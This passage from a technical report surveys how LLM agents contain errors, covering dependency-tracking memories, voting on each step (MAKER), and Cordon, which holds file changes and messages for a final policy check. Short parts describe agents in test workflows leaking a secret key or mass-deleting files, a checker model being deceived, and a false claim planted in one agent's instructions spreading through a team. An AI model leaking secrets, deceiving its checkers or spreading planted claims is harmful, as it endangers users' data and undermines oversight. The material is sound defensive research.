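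- If it reuses an approval that the agent has already spent, the system warns the agent before the call.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but haven't built this defence. They note that the model doing the comparison could misclassify requests or be deliberately deceived. Even without deception, the comparison can be hard, since a second payment of 500 dollars to Bob could be a duplicate or another month's rent.

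Once the agent knows about an unwanted effect, it can offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. In the commission example, it would pay the missing 1,675 dollars. Other examples are refunding a charge, cancelling a booking or sending a correction. These actions don't restore the earlier state. A cancellation may cost a fee, a recipient may refuse to return money, and people may already have acted on the first email. A compensating action also has an external effect, so it needs its own key and log entry. Without them, another rollback could lead to two refunds.

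Some actions, such as sending confidential data to the wrong person, have effects that can't be offset at all. The agent has to hold these actions back until a check has passed.

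## Which designs keep an error from reaching later steps?

Isolation means designing an agent so that an error can reach only some of the later steps and outside systems. A barrier can go between a tool result and the conclusions based on it, between one subtask and the next, around each step, or between the agent and the outside world.

### Recording what rests on what

Suppose the agent with the truncated revenue file has stored four conclusions, each with a note of what it rests on:

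| Conclusion | Rests on |
|---|---|
| Total revenue is 32,000 dollars | The file read |
| The file has a column called "region" | The file read |
| The commission rate is ten per cent | The contract |
| The commission is 3,200 dollars | The total and the rate |

The agent then counts the lines in the file and finds that it read only half of them. The program that manages its memory marks the file read as failed, follows the links forward, and withdraws the total, the column name and the commission. It keeps the rate, which doesn't depend on the file.

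The column name was correct, since half the file was enough to see it. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) points out that dependence on a changed fact is a reason to review a conclusion, not proof that the conclusion is wrong. A conclusion with a second, independent source may not need withdrawing.

The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, a type of AI program from the 1970s and 1980s. According to *PACMI* (2026), Doyle's 1979 version recorded a justification for each conclusion and, when a justification lost its support, relabelled the conclusions that depended on it. De Kleer's 1986 version tracked which sets of assumptions supported each conclusion, so it could work with several sets at once. *PACMI* describes itself as a truth maintenance system for an agent's memory. Unlike in the earlier systems, the memories are ordinary text, so an LLM has to infer how new evidence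 affects them.

*Grounded Continuation* (2026), which applies the idea to LLM conversations, proves that its procedure removes exactly the withdrawn premise and its recorded dependants. The guarantee doesn't cover unrecorded links. If a system records each link with probability 0.9, it withdraws a conclusion three links from a failed result only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, assuming no other path connects them.

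*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent memory called Tether that works this way. The agent publishes software and similar objects, and remembers which ones have passed verification so that it doesn't check them again. In one example, a library uses a model signed with a security key. The library passes verification in the first session. In session 23 the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The stored verdict was true when the agent wrote it and is now false, but it contains no reference to the key.

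Tether adds one field to each verdict, listing the exact versions that the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code finds passing verdicts that depend, directly or indirectly, on a failed or superseded version. The code shows these verdicts as unsettled, which signals that the agent should check them again.

An agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects with an upstream failure. With Tether, it published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. When the fact memory had access to the whole store, the agent still published 25% of the failing objects.

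These results depended on the agent having the links in view. When users stated the dependencies and the verdicts in different sessions, the agent with Tether published 9.4 to 22.1% of the failing objects. The histories were simulated, and they tested a different problem from the truncated file, because every record was true at first and somebody usually announced the failure. If a fault is silent, the links help only after a check finds it.

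At least with small models, code should trace which planned actions are affected when a condition changes. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three open models a list of which actions depended on which conditions, then changed some of the conditions. In 3,150 runs, the models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have withdrawn under any reported setting. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's overall decision accuracy from about 50% to between 83% and 92%, but further tests found that it could also make the model withdraw actions it should have kept. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may do much better.

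Getting correct links is harder than following them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes links that a system records as it runs, links a judge infers later, and links the agent declares. A log can prove that a sub-agent sent a message, but not that the message changed the outcome. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) avoids inference by requiring the agent's software to record what each step used. In a *ReAct* loop, though, the model rereads everything at every step, so any earlier result might have influenced the next one. A system that recorded all these possible links would withdraw nearly everything after the faulty result, which amounts to a rollback.

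### Fresh contexts and short results

If a subtask runs in its own context, its mistakes and abandoned ideas disappear when the subtask ends. The next step receives only a short, typed result, with fixed fields that each hold a fixed kind of value. For example, a sub-agent that reads a revenue file might return only a total.

Some evidence suggests that limiting the history a model sees keeps it accurate over many steps. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns made past errors less likely to cause new ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, give a more extreme example with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier work, models that solved the whole puzzle in one context usually succeeded with up to five or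 six disks and failed completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a fresh call for each move, containing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The error rate per move then stayed about the same as they added disks.

However, the short result may leave out information that would have exposed an error. Suppose the sub-agent ignored a directory listing that showed the file was twice as large as the portion it read. If it returns only "32000", no later step can detect the mismatch. To avoid this, the sub-agent's result could include the row counts suggested earlier for file readers.

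In a rough calculation, the better design depends on the length of the task. In the earlier repair model, which represents a single context, a 1% chance of error and a 2% chance of repair per step leave 68% of runs clean after 100 steps and 67% after 1,000. Suppose separate contexts stop 70% of errors from affecting any result that gets passed on, but later steps can't repair the rest. Then 74% of runs (0.997^100) are clean after 100 steps, but only 5% after 1,000. The single context becomes the better choice after about 130 steps. That crossover point depends on made-up numbers, but without any repair, even a low rate of leaked errors eventually ruins most runs.

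Agents may not use the lost evidence much. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually ignored contrary evidence even when it was in their input. The researchers judged that giving the unused evidence to an independent reader would have been one of the controls most likely to help. A system could therefore keep the full record of each subtask outside the main context and give it to a separate checker, though nobody has tested this on those runs.

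### Voting on every step

Once each agent sees only the current position, no later agent can tell that an earlier move was wrong. Meyerson and colleagues therefore correct errors before passing a result on. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

1. Several calls to the same model independently propose the next move and the position after it.
2. The system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format.
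3. It keeps asking for proposals until one of them is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next step.

If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. With a 1% error rate, the chance of getting all of them right is 34% if the required lead k is 3, and 99% if it is 4. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes roughly k calls when p is close to 1, so for a very long task the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

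Voting works much better on small steps than on large ones. If each call had to make 100 moves with a 1% error rate per move, complete answers would rarely match, and the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much to reach the same voting lead. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with k = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate thinking mode. The system made every move correctly. This was a single run, but it had over a million steps, which gives 95% confidence that the average error rate after voting was below about three per million.

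The formula assumes that voters make independent mistakes. Suppose each voter is wrong on 1% of steps, and compare a single voter with a simple majority of three:

| Method | Clean after 100 steps | Clean after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One voter | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Three voters, independent errors | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Three voters, a fifth of errors shared by all | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Any number of voters, a fifth of errors shared by all | At most 0.82 | At most 0.14 |

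If the three voters' errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on only 0.03% of steps. If all three share a fifth of their errors, they agree on a wrong answer in 0.2% of steps, and adding voters with the same shared errors doesn't lower that rate. A silent tool fault is the extreme case, since all voters that read the same truncated file get the same wrong total.

Some errors in MAKER's run were correlated. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted responses reduced these double errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In an earlier test, two runs of 10,000 random moves had no errors on the same step, but this is weak evidence of independence. At an error rate of 0.1%,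 each run would contain about ten errors. Even if each error had a one-in-five chance of being shared, the two runs would have none in common about 11% of the time.

It isn't clear how well the method would work on ordinary tasks. The puzzle has a known division into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. Each move also has one correct answer, so the system can count votes by exact match, and the researchers could measure the error rate before the main run. If the strategy had been wrong, the voters would still have followed it. This is a serious limitation, since many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied began with a bad plan or brief.

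Meyerson and colleagues suggest that agents could also propose and vote on how to divide a task into subtasks. They report promising first results on multiplying large numbers, but that task also has a known method and one right answer. They leave open whether every important problem has such a division, and whether it can be found with a practical amount of computation. Voting could still help with parts of a less orderly task, such as choosing the arguments of a tool call. The agent could compare several proposed calls and run only the winner.

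### Holding effects until the end

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, delay the external effects of a task until the system can check the task as a whole. Their program, Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools:

1. When the agent changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a private version of the workspace. Later steps see the change, but nobody else does.
2. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox with a record of the earlier results it came from.
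3. At the end, Cordon checks the changes and pending requests together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and a policy.
4. If they pass, Cordon makes the file changes real and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking each action separately can miss problems that arise from a combination of actions. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each action is normal, but together they could leak the key.

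The researchers built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 before any harm was done, detected 5 only afterwards, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers chose the five risks to show what checks on single actions miss, and they wrote the versions of the existing defences themselves.

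They also tested recovery in 15 trials of five scripted failures, checking whether the agent could resume properly. It did so in all 15 trials with Cordon. Restoring the files with Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, worked in none, and using Git to reset and clean the whole folder worked in 12. Cordon took about 4 milliseconds to discard the changes. Its full recovery, including the failed step and the check, took about 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

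Cordon's effect on running time depended on how it handled approvals. The table covers the 45 risky workflows and includes time spent waiting for approval.

| Setting | Average time (s) | Calls to the model | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.6 | 162 | 1.89 |
| Approve every request | 31.4 | 119 | 1.36 |
| Reject risky requests | 23.6 | 125 | 1.42 |
| Mixed | 31.1 | 127 | 1.45 |

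Approving every request made tasks 23% slower on average, while rejecting the risky ones made them 7.5% faster. Excluding waiting time, all three settings were about 25 to 28% faster than running without Cordon and used 24 to 28% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to ending unsafe runs early, so one shouldn't expect them on harmless tasks. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon (90.0% on τ-bench and 100% on Terminal-Bench) as without it (87.5% and 100%).

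None of these tests involved a false tool result, and Cordon's rules wouldn't catch one directly. They would allow a 3,200 dollar commission payment based on a truncated file, as long as the recipient was correct and the agent had permission to make the payment. But the payment would wait in the outbox while the agent worked, so the agent could still cancel it if a later step revealed the truncation. Cordon's record of where each request came from would also show which pending payments depended on that file.

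In the repair model, with a 10% chance of repair per step, errors that became permanent lowered the share of clean runs after 1,000 steps from 91% to 40%. Holding back every external effect could avoid this drop, but the final check would still have to catch errors in the other 9% of runs.

Holding everything back isn't always possible. An agent that needs a colleague's answer has to send the question first, so such a task would need several checks, with a release after each. Cordon also covers only actions that pass through it. It blocks or records tools whose effects it can't observe, and it can't take back a request once released.

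### Do several agents contain errors or multiply them?

Designs that separate contexts often use separate agents, which can check each other's work or repeat each other's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of team structure, model and benchmark. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning and software engineering. Every setup had the same tools and total token budget.

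In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a lead agent, and the other agents can also exchange messages.

| Structure | Success (%) | Extra turns (%) | "Error amplification" | Failure rate relative to one agent |
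|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 58 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7 | 263 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3 | 285 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 515 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The paper's abstract and introduction emphasise that teams without central checking spread errors more, but the figure of 17.2 cannot mean that these teams failed 17 times as often. A single agent failed 53% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a failure ratio of only 1.87. The last column shows this ratio, calculated from the average success rates, and the differences are much smaller. The paper gives a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3.

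The amplification factor instead estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The highest value is hard to interpret because it belongs to independent agents, which don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them when they classified the errors. Each structure also has a single value for all six benchmarks. In a statistical model that included other measures of coordination, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66). Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between structures better than the spread of errors does.

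*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on how often a team of n agents fails when each does one part of a task and any uncorrected error makes the whole task fail. If their errors are independent, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent fails at its part. With four agents and a 10% error rate, the team fails 34% of the time, or 3.4 times as often. If a lead agent catches half the errors, the team's failure rate falls to 19%. The paper cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 next to this limit, but they measure something else.

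The rate of factual errors in the same study is a more direct measure. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Checking seems to remove some errors, but under a fixed budget it leaves less effort for the task itself, and average success hardly changed.

Results varied much more by type of task than the average shows. On financial analysis, success rose from 35% with one agent to 63% with a centralized team, because the agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, success fell from 57% with one agent to 28% with a centralized team and 17% with an independent one. In one team, the first agent looked up a recipe, the second checked an inventory that every agent could see, and only the third made the object.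 Dividing a task can therefore do more harm than good when each action depends on the last. MAKER avoided much of this problem because the puzzle's whole state fits into a short message.

These results have other limits. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so their intervals typically extend 20 percentage points either way. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and equal token budgets may put teams at a disadvantage, since people often give them more tokens in real use. The results for independent teams also cover only the case where nobody compares the answers. MAKER's voters work independently too, but the system compares their proposals, so disagreements expose errors.

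*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how a false claim spreads between agents. The researchers planted one in the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the team adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the claim spread one agent at a time. The researchers' model predicts faster spread when an agent hears from several others, because each repetition gives it another chance to adopt the claim. If each message has a 30% chance of convincing the agent, three messages have a 66% chance. Three repeats are no better evidence than one, so source labels would be useful here too.
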